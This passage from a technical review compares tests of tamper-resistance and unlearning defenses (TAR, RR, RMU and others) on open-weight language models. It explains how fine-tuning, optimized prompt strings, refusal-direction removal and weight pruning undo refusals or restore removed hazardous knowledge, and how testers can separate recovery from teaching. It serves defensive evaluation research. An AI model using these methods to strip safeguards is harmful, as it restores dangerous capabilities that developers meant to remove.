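### What the cap on lost ability does

Without the 10 percent cap, the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, so it would probably have been much less useful to an attacker.

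The cap also affects the result. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10 to 20 percent, the harmfulness scores rose, sharply so for two small Qwen models. No single value is correct, since attackers differ in how much ability they need the model to keep. Someone who wants abusive messages could tolerate a bigger loss than someone who wants help with a technical problem.

The cap is relative to each model's own score, so an attacked version of TAR qualified if it kept about 16 percent accuracy, while the undefended model had to keep about 40 percent. The benchmark has 560 questions, so a score of 18 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The cap allowed TAR to lose only 1.8 points, so chance may have affected which attacks on TAR counted, although using the same questions before and after an attack would reduce the noise.

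Taking the highest score from many trials also favors lucky results, as counting any success among 20 outputs did in the embedding tests. The problem is less serious here because an attacker who finds a configuration that works has a model that will keep giving harmful answers, whereas a lucky output happens only once. A tester can check for luck by trying the highest-scoring model on new requests.

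Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, including their own implementation of TAR, to three 8-billion-parameter models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Their TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to 7–9 percent, and harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

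The defenses did better against a weaker attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was 2 percent harmful. After a search for better training settings, a defense called Booster lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 whatever the settings. A company that sells fine-tuning, limits how long customers may train and screens their data faces something closer to the weaker attack, so a defense like Booster could be worth using there even though it gives little protection to a model with open weights.

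In preliminary tests, larger models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. The larger models had no special defenses, so these results don't show how well a method such as TAR would work at that size.

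### Steps claimed and steps confirmed

TAR's history is typical of the field. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding from the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent tests have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Some of the difference is probably because developers know the attacks they trained against and have less reason than outsiders to keep tuning an attack that has failed.

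The number of steps is also a crude measure of how much fine-tuning an attack involves. Five hundred steps at a batch size of 64 use 32,000 examples, counting any repeats, while the attacks on refusal used a set of 541 conversations. A claim of resistance to 500 steps means little without the batch size, the data and the range of learning rates.

*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that one published attack of 10,000 steps on a fairly small model probably cost about $200. At that price, 500 steps would cost about $10 and 50,000 steps about $1,000. So even if a model of that size did resist tens of thousands of steps, this would add only modestly to an attacker's computing bill, although the attacker would also need suitable data and some skill. Costs rise with model size, and the post reports no known rigorous study of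 how the number of steps needed changes with size.

Even a careful measurement of how many fine-tuning steps a defense withstands covers only one kind of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines may not need to change its weights, because manipulating prompts or internal states costs much less. A defense that raised the price of fine-tuning to thousands of dollars would not deter an attacker who could get the same answers by removing the refusal direction.

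## Checking that a test recovers a behavior instead of creating it

Fine-tuning a model until it answers dangerous questions may recover knowledge the model still had or teach it that knowledge. Only recovery shows that removal failed. A model that had lost the knowledge completely could relearn it and might then score the same as one that had it all along. Prompts and optimized vectors can also supply information, so a tester has to check how much of the result came from the test.

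### Forcing an answer

Each WMDP question has four options, so picking the right one takes only two bits of information. A single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits. If a tester optimizes a separate string for each question, with the correct letter as the target, the string can probably push almost any model to that letter. It could push the model to a wrong letter just as well, so high scores from such an attack are poor evidence of knowledge.

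The usual check is to require one attack to work on many questions, most of which were not used to find it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried this on three versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B. The first was the publicly released RMU model. They trained the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of answers the model should forget, and the third with DPO to refuse questions on the subject, as an example of ordinary refusal training.

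They used only six questions to search for a string, which they put in front of the prompt because RMU disrupts the model's states from the first hazardous term onward. They scored each model on all 1,273 biosecurity questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with results from three interventions that did not use an optimized prompt. The original Zephyr model scored 64.4 percent.

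| Intervention | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| One string in front of every question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing one direction at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting between 0.9 and 2.4 percent of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

The answers to six questions amount to 12 bits, so the search had no obvious way to put the answers to the other 1,267 into the string. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, are less sure. They calculate that a 100-token string can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, which is enough for the 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits or so needed to answer 55 percent of 1,300 questions. But 1,500 bits is an upper limit, and the string's capacity would be a serious objection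 only if the search had used most of the benchmark.

Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biosecurity questions until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimize a string on it. When they put that string before the questions given to the original small model, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string might instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had, or made it better at multiple-choice tests. The original model had not undergone unlearning, yet its 14-point gain is more than half of the 24-point gain on the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues give no figure for the same attack on the original Zephyr, so it is unclear how much of their gain has the same cause.

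Another check is to limit the length of the text the attack adds. Feng and colleagues use the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest added text that produces it. If the ratio is well above 1, the model probably supplied part of the answer itself. For written answers to the biosecurity questions, the median was 2.5 for the original Zephyr model, 1.25 after unlearning with RMU and 1.58 after unlearning with NPO, so unlearning made the answers harder to extract but far from impossible. The ratio is of little use when the answer is a single letter. The attack then only had to make the right letter beat the other three, and the search could use five tokens, or about 75 bits, to make that two-bit choice. The unlearned models did almost as well as the original on this test, as expected if the attack was mostly forcing answers.

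### Teaching the answer

Fine-tuning on hazardous text has a weakness as a test of removal, because the text may contain the answers. Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on five hazardous examples raised the RMU model's accuracy to 62.4 percent. That would be very fast learning, but a skeptic could still object that the examples came from the hazardous subject.

The ten retain-set examples in the table largely answer this objection. The RMU model trained three times on ten passages of general biology, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and its WMDP accuracy rose by almost 32 points, or about 400 questions. Ten thousand tokens of general biology can't plausibly have taught it that much about biosecurity hazards. Its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, and a thousand examples restored the original WMDP accuracy in all three models.

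The result is slightly harder to interpret for NPO and DPO, because their examples were multiple-choice questions, which gave the models practice in the format of the test.

Interventions that only remove parts of a model are also unlikely to teach it facts. Łucki and colleagues removed a direction at each layer of the RMU model, as in abliteration, but computed it from the average difference between that model's activations and the original's. This restored accuracy to the original level. Deleting 0.9 percent of the weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. The testers used hazardous questions to decide what to remove, but choosing a few directions, or under 1 percent of the weights, is unlikely to add hundreds of facts.

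### Facts that give no clue to each other

Training on even unrelated text might help a model a little, and counting training steps doesn't show whether a test recovered knowledge or taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that when accuracy returns after some number of steps, nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would have needed. They instead train on some of the forbidden facts and test on others that nobody could infer from the first set.

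They start from a definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after successful unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

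The tester randomly divides the facts into a training set T and a test set V, applies unlearning to both, then fine-tunes the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. If unlearning removed all the facts, fine-tuning on T does not help the model recall those in V. If unlearning only made the facts hard to reach, fine-tuning on T may make those in V reachable again.

Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing, from each of four collections:

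- the years of major events in the twentieth century;
- MMLU questions, grouped into categories with little in common;
- WMDP questions, after removing those that relied on the same information;
- random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught to the model by fine-tuning.

The experiments covered RMU and two other unlearning methods, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the material it should forget while keeping its performance on the rest. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions.

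For knowledge from the original training, the unlearned models' accuracy on V after retraining was at least 88 percent of the original model's after the same retraining. These models had lost no more than 5 percent of their accuracy on the retain set, but stronger unlearning was not much more effective. When RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25 percent, retraining still recovered most of the knowledge about years.

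The ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it gives credit for guesses. Let O and D be the scores of the original and unlearned models after retraining, and N the score of a model that never had the facts. The share of knowledge recovered is then

(D − N) / (O − N).

If O were 70 percent and N 31 percent, a ratio of 88 percent would mean that D was 61.6 percent and that the attack had still recovered most of the knowledge, about 78 percent.

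Deeb and Roger measured N for the birthdays by retraining a model that had never learned them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They searched over several learning rates and training lengths, so part of the difference is probably luck. The test therefore created very little of the accuracy it measured, at least for birthdays. It could create more in the other collections, where the facts are not random.

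They also checked that the test could find knowledge they had deliberately left in place. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then trained it to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping the first half fixed. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on T raised it to 83 percent.

Facts taught by fine-tuning can be easier to remove than facts from the original training. After unlearning by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, retraining on the invented birthdays recovered under 35 percent of the original model's accuracy. If the original model scored near 100 percent, that is about what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would score. Testing an unlearning method on invented facts may therefore overstate how well it works.

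Passing the test does not prove that a method removed the facts, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. If the method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might leave V suppressed. The test also requires independent facts, so it cannot be used for skills such as programming. A readiness to comply with harmful requests seems no easier to divide into such facts.

Fine-tuning a model on some facts can also raise its accuracy on others that seem unrelated. TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, consists of questions about invented authors. Feng and colleagues turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that predates the benchmark, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it could not have seen the invented authors in its original training. The questions apparently share patterns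 that help a model guess. Without a control like the one for birthdays, a tester would have mistaken the gain for recovered knowledge.

### The form of the answer

Instead of scoring WMDP by the most probable letter, a tester can show the model only the question q and compare the probabilities of the answers' texts, choosing the answer a with the highest value of

(1/|a|) · log Pr(a | q),

where |a| is the length of the answer. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought the unlearned models close to the original's accuracy when they scored letters, but not when they scored text, with the largest gap for NPO. The optimized string that gave 53.9 percent by letters gave only 26.3 percent by the alternative method.

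The second figure is hard to interpret because Feng and colleagues describe it in one place as the accuracy of answers the model wrote freely, and in another as a result of scoring text. If the model was choosing among four texts, 26.3 percent is about what guessing would give. If it was writing its own answers, guessing would get almost none right, so 26.3 percent would be evidence of considerable knowledge.

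The gap between formats also appears in models that haven't undergone unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) scored several ordinary models both ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72.4 percent on the biosecurity questions by letters but 46.3 percent by text, on the 1,076 questions that make sense without the options. A tester who changes the format therefore has to rescore the original model too.

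Scores by letter can be too high because some questions can be answered from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option answers 46 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, and O'Brien and colleagues removed these to make a harder set of 868. A model whose training data contained little about biological threats still scored 39.9 percent on the full set and 34.7 percent on the harder one. A model without that knowledge could therefore reach the 35.2 percent that the TAR model averaged after fine-tuning.

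The format can also change which method looks better. Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would make each model answer correctly and counted success in three ways. The table compares the unlearned models with the original Zephyr.

| What counted as a success | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The right letter is more probable than any other token | Much lower | Much lower |
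| The model writes out the right answer | Lower | Usually higher |

Łucki and colleagues had judged NPO more robust than RMU because its multiple-choice scores recovered less under most attacks. RMU did better on written answers, which are closer to what a malicious user wants. Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate what an attack has restored. Łucki and colleagues themselves noticed that their attack strings could get the RMU model to answer in normal prose again, but that the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

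Multiple-choice letters are still useful for detecting what remains, since a model may recognize a right answer that it can't write. Recovery in any format counts against a claim of removal if a control shows that the test didn't force or teach the behavior. Models generally needed fewer fine-tuning examples to recover when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who guesses the format wrong may pass a defense that would otherwise fail.

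Feng and colleagues draw two principles from this. "Minimal information injection" means a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and "downstream task awareness" means it should cover the ways people will use the model. They recommend that testers state how much information an attack may add and report results across formats. They admit that their measures of added information are rough. Counting the bits in a string, for instance, gives the same number whether the search for it used six questions or the whole benchmark.

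### Models that never saw the material

The best control is a model that never had the knowledge, but usually no such model exists. O'Brien and colleagues trained some from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 terms associated with biological threats, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training run. They also trained a model on the unfiltered data and applied RR to it, both alone and together with training against simulated attacks on its activations.

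They then gave the models the same tests. The results for RR were similar with and without the additional training.

| Test | Filtered models | Unfiltered model with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Hazardous knowledge did not increase | Hazardous knowledge returned quickly |
| Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Substantial resistance | Much weaker resistance |
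| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Mostly failed to use the passage |
| Fine-tuning, then a passage containing the answer | Answered well | Answered well |

The Wikipedia test separates the models most clearly. The articles had little or nothing to do with biological threats, so the model with RR must already have had most of the knowledge it regained. The filtered models' scores didn't rise, which shows that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't make a model appear to know things it doesn't. This supports Łucki and colleagues' use of unrelated data.

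Supplying a passage that contained the answer reversed the test results. The filtered models failed even though they lacked the knowledge, because they could repeat the answer from the passage. The model with RR still had the knowledge but passed, because RR disrupts its processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. This property is useful in a model that can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can run the search doesn't need the model much. But passing the test doesn't show whether the weights contain the knowledge.

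A model that lacks the knowledge can fail a test even when the prompt doesn't supply the answer. O'Brien and colleagues optimized a single set of changes to the activations on 32 questions, and it raised the filtered models' scores on other questions. This attack passed the usual check against forcing, but it worked only when the models could see the answer options, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models a general way of guessing. Using many questions and also scoring answers by their text would have caught this.

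Training can raise scores without teaching any facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite hazardous biology papers to be full of errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last part of training, hoping to make the filtered models even harder to teach. The models' scores rose instead in many of the tests, possibly because the text made them more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

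Fine-tuning on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents gave both models practice with the format. It raised accuracy by about two points for each and left the filtered model about ten points behind the unfiltered one, so the filtered model probably scored low because it lacked knowledge of the subject. The small gap is a weakness of the study, because even complete recovery would raise the score by only about ten points on the harder questions. The unfiltered model had far less training than commercial models of its size and had limited knowledge to begin with.

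O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so a tester can try a new test on them first. If the test raises a filtered model's score by 15 points, a similar rise in an unlearned model is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

This control works less well for harmful compliance, which is what Zou and colleagues first used RR to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two small models from another group, one of which was trained without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the ordinary one, and it was easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples. They suggest that a developer can leave out the small number of documents a fact comes from, but that a readiness to comply needs no precise knowledge. If so, a model can acquire that readiness from a few examples whether or not its original training data contained any, and a test that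 produces compliance may not show whether it recovered the behavior or created it.

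## Comparing the verdicts and finding why they differ

Most of the tests described so far came from different laboratories, and each laboratory chose its own attacks and scoring. Some also trained their own copies of a defense. Any of these choices may explain why two verdicts conflict. The developers' papers rarely settle the matter, because developers tend to test a method against the attacks they designed it to resist. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, listed the robustness tests in the papers behind twelve unlearning methods. In their classification, developers had tested RR and RMU only against attacks on the input, TAR only against attacks on the weights, and just two of the twelve methods against both.

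Che and colleagues avoided the problem by running the same eleven attacks on every model in their main experiment.

### One set of attacks for every model

They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to try to delete its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions during each training run, which made 65 models including the original. For each model, they measured accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions before and after every attack.

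Five attacks changed only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt searched for a string using the model's gradients, BEAST searched using the probability of the text, and PAIR had a second language model propose and refine additions. The fifth was a short introduction that the researchers wrote by hand. Each attack looked for one text that would work on many questions, so it was harder to succeed by forcing the answer to each question separately.

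The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two attacks each optimized a vector, one at the input and the other at layer 5. A third deleted the 15 percent of weights that contributed least to the model's activations. The remaining three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text with LoRA, one on biology text with LoRA, and one on biology text with all weights trainable.

To compare methods, let O be the original model's accuracy, U the accuracy after unlearning and A the accuracy after an attack. The share of the lost accuracy that the attack brings back is

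(A − U) / (O − U).

In the table, accuracy is a fraction, so guessing scores 0.25, and the MT-Bench grade is divided by ten. The original model scored 0.70 on WMDP and 0.78 on MT-Bench. The last two columns are calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper. For RR, the best prompt attack gives (0.28 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or about 5 percent, and the best tampering attack gives (0.66 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or about 91 percent.

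| Method | WMDP, no attack | WMDP, best prompt attack | WMDP, best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Share returned by prompts | Share returned by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 5% | 91% |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 2% | 19% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 18% | 70% |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 30% | 102% |

Before any attack, all four methods look equally successful. By accuracy after the attacks, RR ranked second of the eight methods against prompts but sixth against tampering. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference a little, since several methods finished within a few points of RR under tampering. The comparison with RMU is clearer. Lower accuracy is better here, and RR beat RMU against prompts (0.28 to 0.34) but did worse against tampering (0.66 to 0.57). Both models could still hold a conversation, so a developer's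 choice between them would depend on which type of attack they had tested.

The smallest differences in the table are not meaningful because the scores are rounded to two decimals. The share of lost accuracy that prompts restored could be anywhere from 2 to 7 percent for RR and from 0 to 5 percent for TAR. ELM reached 102 percent because the attacked model scored slightly higher than the original model did without an attack. This is a weakness in the formula, and the fairest ceiling would be the original model's score under the same attack.

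The prompt attacks had plenty of compute. Che and colleagues count between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes for GCG, and at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes for each fine-tuning attack. These figures are rough because the passes processed different amounts of text. The paper's main text also limits every fine-tuning run to 16 updates on at most 128 examples, but its appendix lists four of the nine configurations with 400 examples and 25 to 50 updates. Even 50 updates is few compared with the hundreds that TAR's developers tested.

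TAR ranked first against tampering. Its MT-Bench score of 0.12, however, corresponds to a grade of 1.2 on a scale whose lowest grade is 1. Che and colleagues call its resistance "unremarkable" for this reason. (They also write that one of the nine fine-tuning runs added more than ten points to TAR's accuracy, which does not fit the eight points in their table of results.)

The benchmark's TAR model was probably worse than the released ones. It had 200 rounds of training with 16 simulated attack steps in each, far less than Tamirisa and colleagues used for hazardous knowledge. The released versions, which scored 6.3 and 5.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, were damaged but still usable. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about how well TAR can work when its developers train it. But it does show that ranking models by tampering resistance alone can put a nearly useless one first.

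### How far one test predicts another

If one attack's results predicted another's, a tester could skip the attacks that take the most compute. To find out, Che and colleagues built a table of 65 models by eleven attacks, in which entry Aᵢⱼ is the increase in model i's WMDP accuracy under attack j. They subtracted the averages and multiplied each row by the square root of that model's unlearning score, which is high when a model has lost the hazardous knowledge and kept its general ability.

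They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined patterns that account for most of the differences in a table. Three patterns explained 89 percent of the variation, so knowing three numbers about a model would give a fairly good idea of all eleven results. One number would not be enough, so rankings could reverse from one test to another.

The prompt attacks gave similar results, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 across the models, so a tester who runs five of them learns much less than from five independent tests. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gave results similar to the prompt attacks that use no gradients. Fine-tuning on biology text gave different results, and the versions that changed every weight also varied a good deal from one another.

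The success of four of the tampering attacks (the two vector attacks, weight deletion and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text) correlated positively with the success of prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology text was less useful for predicting which models were vulnerable to prompts, but it usually worked better than any prompt attack. The better of the two biology attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

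The researchers also used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Only team members affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. The correlations were weaker for this attack, though deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still had some predictive value. Fine-tuning on biology text was at least as effective as the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models.

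These counts support using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but not as a guarantee. Unlike the best embedding attack, a short fine-tuning run can do worse than the best prompt, as it did in the five exceptions.

Che and colleagues then tried to predict the worst result that any prompt attack would give for a model. They fitted the prediction on seven unlearning methods and tested it on the one they had left out. When the prediction used four attacks, including tampering among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The five best combinations of three attacks all included at least one form of tampering. For the average result over the prompt attacks, tampering gave no consistent improvement, and other prompt attacks were the best predictors.

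Predictions did not carry over well from one measure of knowledge to another. WMDP accuracy correlated at 0.64 with the institute's own test of potentially harmful biology capabilities, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Success in tampering with a model's WMDP score predicted little of the rest, except for weak correlations with deleting weights and with fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

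The 65 models are the original plus eight saved versions from each of eight training runs. Versions from the same run have much in common, so the effective sample is smaller than 65. The researchers warn against reading their p-values as formal tests. Every model also descends from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The analysis weighted models by unlearning score, so TAR, which scored low, hardly counted. TAR is the method in the set that trains against fine-tuning, so it is the most likely to break a link between fine-tuning results and results from the other tests.

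### The same comparison for refusal

Che and colleagues repeated the exercise on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using harmful requests instead of biology questions. The nine included the unmodified model, the released refusal versions of RR and TAR, and a model that its developer had trained to comply with any request. The fine-tuning was again light, with 16 or 64 examples and 2 to 16 updates.

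Tampering succeeded against every model with safety training. In eight of the nine cases, the better fine-tuning attack also beat the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was the model its developer had trained to comply, which fine-tuning could do little to make more compliant.

The researchers tested only nine models and found no clear correlation between tampering and the prompt attacks. Three patterns explained 96 percent of the variation, but data from nine models can contain at most eight independent patterns, so this figure is less impressive than the 89 percent for unlearning.

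They also tried Cascade, a multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. The tampering results correlated with Cascade's, but fine-tuning did not generally exceed Cascade the way it had exceeded the single-turn prompts. A tester who treats light fine-tuning as the upper limit on what a user could achieve by typing would therefore underestimate what a user could achieve over a long conversation.

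### Two benchmarks that disagree

Fan and colleagues ran a second comparison, of twelve unlearning methods including RR, TAR, RMU and ELM, on the same base model and biology questions. They sorted the methods into three families by what the training does. The first, which includes NPO, pushes the model's predictions away from those of the original model. The second, which includes RR, RMU and TAR, disrupts the model's internal states. The third trains the model to reject questions on the subject.

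Their results depended on which text was used for fine-tuning. The methods that push predictions away generally held up better when the tester fine-tuned on some of the material that the model should have forgotten. The methods that disrupt internal states were more resistant when the tester adapted the model to an unrelated task. Saying that a method "survived fine-tuning" is therefore incomplete, because the choice of text can decide which family looks stronger.

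The two benchmarks seem to conflict about prompts. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreak prompts is more closely related to resistance to fine-tuning on the forgotten material. Che and colleagues found that the results of prompt attacks resembled those of fine-tuning on harmless text. The studies tested different methods, and Fan and colleagues compared families of methods while Che and colleagues correlated results across individual models, so neither refutes the other. Together they are a good reason not to use a single fine-tuning run in place of a prompt test.

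Fan and colleagues also point out that Che and colleagues measured robustness only by multiple-choice accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that such scores often overstate how well unlearning has worked, and they added questions that the model must answer in its own words. The numbers in the table above might be different if the models were tested with such questions.

### Finding the cause of a conflict

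Conflicting verdicts on a defense can have at least five causes, and more than one may apply to the same pair of tests. The table lists the checks roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The defense passed by breaking the model | Give the defended model ordinary tasks that require written answers, with no attack | It does badly on harmless tasks too |
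| The tests had different targets | Measure compliance and knowledge on the same model, before and after the same attack | One score moves and the other stays about the same |
| One attack was weak | Tune the attack that failed without giving the tester more access | Its success rate climbs toward that of the other attack |
| The testers had different access | Tune attacks at each level of access until more effort stops helping | A gap between the levels remains |
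| One test created what it found | Run it on a model that never had the knowledge | The control's score rises about as much as the defended model's |

#### A broken model

A low score on ordinary tasks may mean that the defense destroyed ability, or only that the model now refuses too much. Removing the refusal direction can help separate the two. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo and colleagues compared their models' replies to everyday instructions with reference answers using ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping wording. Removing the direction raised the score from 31.6 to 34.5 for the undefended 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.3 to 35.1 for SEAM, but lowered it from 28.9 to 21.6 for TAR. TAR's MMLU accuracy also stayed near 48 percent, about 20 points below the undefended model's. Excessive refusal therefore does not explain TAR's poor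 results, and a loss of ability is more likely.

Their results at three model sizes suggest the same thing. Removing the refusal direction made the TAR models comply with 16 percent of the BeaverTails requests at 1 billion parameters, 22 percent at 3 billion and 26 percent at 8 billion. TAR's loss on the everyday instructions shrank over the same range, from 6.1 points to 3.7 and then 2.7. So TAR resisted best at the size where it had damaged the model most. Three models are too few to establish that the damage caused the resistance, but the damaged models may have been unable to carry out some of the requests they refused or failed.

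If training damages a model so much that it can barely write, passing a test for harmful behavior is poor evidence that training removed that behavior specifically. Failing the test is still informative, because a model that gives harmful answers despite the damage clearly still has the behavior. Attacks can also damage a model's general ability, so Hossain and colleagues discard attacks that reduce it too much.

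#### Different targets

An attack can change how readily a model complies without changing its knowledge. In Kuo and colleagues' experiment, removing the refusal direction from the undefended model raised compliance from 13 to 85 percent, while one version of the edit lowered MMLU accuracy only from 68.0 to 67.0 percent. Testers could therefore correctly report a large effect if they measured compliance and almost no effect if they asked factual questions.

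This cause is easy to miss because different models can share a defense's name. "RR" refers both to the model that Zou and colleagues trained against harmful requests in general and to the one that Che and colleagues trained to forget biology. Tamirisa and colleagues measured 84.8 percent compliance on the first, while the WMDP score of 0.66 is for the second. TAR also has two versions that are easy to confuse. Checking that two numbers come from the same weights before comparing them avoids this mistake.

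The answer format is also part of the target, since Feng and colleagues reached different verdicts from letter choices than from written answers. Scoring the same model in both formats shows whether the format explains the conflict.

#### A weak attack

Kuo and colleagues ran searches for the best way to remove the refusal direction, and their results show how the success of one attack depends on the effort put into it. The table gives the results for SEAM on BeaverTails, in percent.

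| Versions tried | Chosen at random | Chosen by their success on separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 58 |
| 5 | 16 | 69 |
| 10 | 26 | 70 |
| 20 | 39 | 72 |
| All 96 | 73 | 73 |

A tester who tried one version at random would have concluded that SEAM withstands the attack. A tester with the same access and number of tries, who had first checked which version worked on other requests, would have reported 58 percent. The random column is still rising at 20 versions, which indicates that the search is too short. The other column has almost stopped rising by ten, so more searching of that kind is unlikely to help.

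When an attack's success rate stops rising, a different attack may still do better. More steps might never have made the first embedding attack on circuit breakers succeed, but it did succeed after Schwinn and Geisler redesigned it. Testers should therefore vary the attack method as well as the amount of effort.

The dispute over TAR's resistance to fine-tuning comes mostly from how the attacks were run. Qi and colleagues had the same access as Tamirisa and colleagues, but were more successful at undoing the safeguards by using new random seeds and raising the learning rate gradually at the start of fine-tuning.

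#### Different access

When a gap remains after careful tuning, the two tests probably disagree because one tester could do things the other could not. RR's biology results fit this explanation so far, since neither Che and colleagues' long prompt searches nor Jang and colleagues' rewordings restored much accuracy. Both verdicts can be correct, because one applies to people who can only type prompts and the other to people who have the weights.

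This explanation is always provisional, because someone may find a stronger prompt attack. The first conflict over RR and harmful requests also looked like a difference in access, until human red-teamers and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack got far more harmful answers using text alone. Much of the gap was due to the earlier prompt attacks being weak.

A similar correction may apply to tests of knowledge removal. Li, Han and colleagues' human red-teamers got much more out of an RMU model than automated attacks did, and Che and colleagues' benchmark did not include hours of manual questioning for each model. A tester who wants to attribute a conflict to the level of access should include people, or a strong adaptive search, at the lower level.

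#### A test that creates its own result

Che and colleagues' best-tampering column gives the highest score over several attacks, and some of the fine-tuning used hazardous biology text. They had no model that had never learned the biology to compare against, so the column alone cannot rule out new learning.

Another of their results is much harder to explain as teaching. In the shortest run, they fine-tuned each model with a single update on 64 passages of harmless biology, at most 32,768 tokens in total. This raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. As with Łucki and colleagues' ten passages, that is too little text to have plausibly taught the answers, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

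This run is inconclusive when the single update does not change the model's behavior, because the model may have lost the knowledge or the update may have been too small to recover it. If the model then shows the knowledge after a longer run on hazardous text, only a control, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models or facts kept out of the fine-tuning data, can show whether it recovered the knowledge or learned it from that text.

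## Choosing which test decides and what can be certified

Tests can still conflict after an evaluator has ruled out weak attacks, broken models and tests that create their own results. RR's biology version, for example, withstood careful prompt attacks but not light fine-tuning, and both results seem correct. More testing won't show which result should decide whether the defense worked, so the evaluator needs a rule. Published work contains arguments for three.

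Under an access rule, the deciding test is the one that matches what a real attacker could do. Under a severity rule, it is the harshest valid test, regardless of who could run it. A test is valid here if it neither teaches the model the behavior nor leaves the model useless. Under a wording rule, the deciding test is the one that could show the developer's claim to be false.

### Matching the attacker's access

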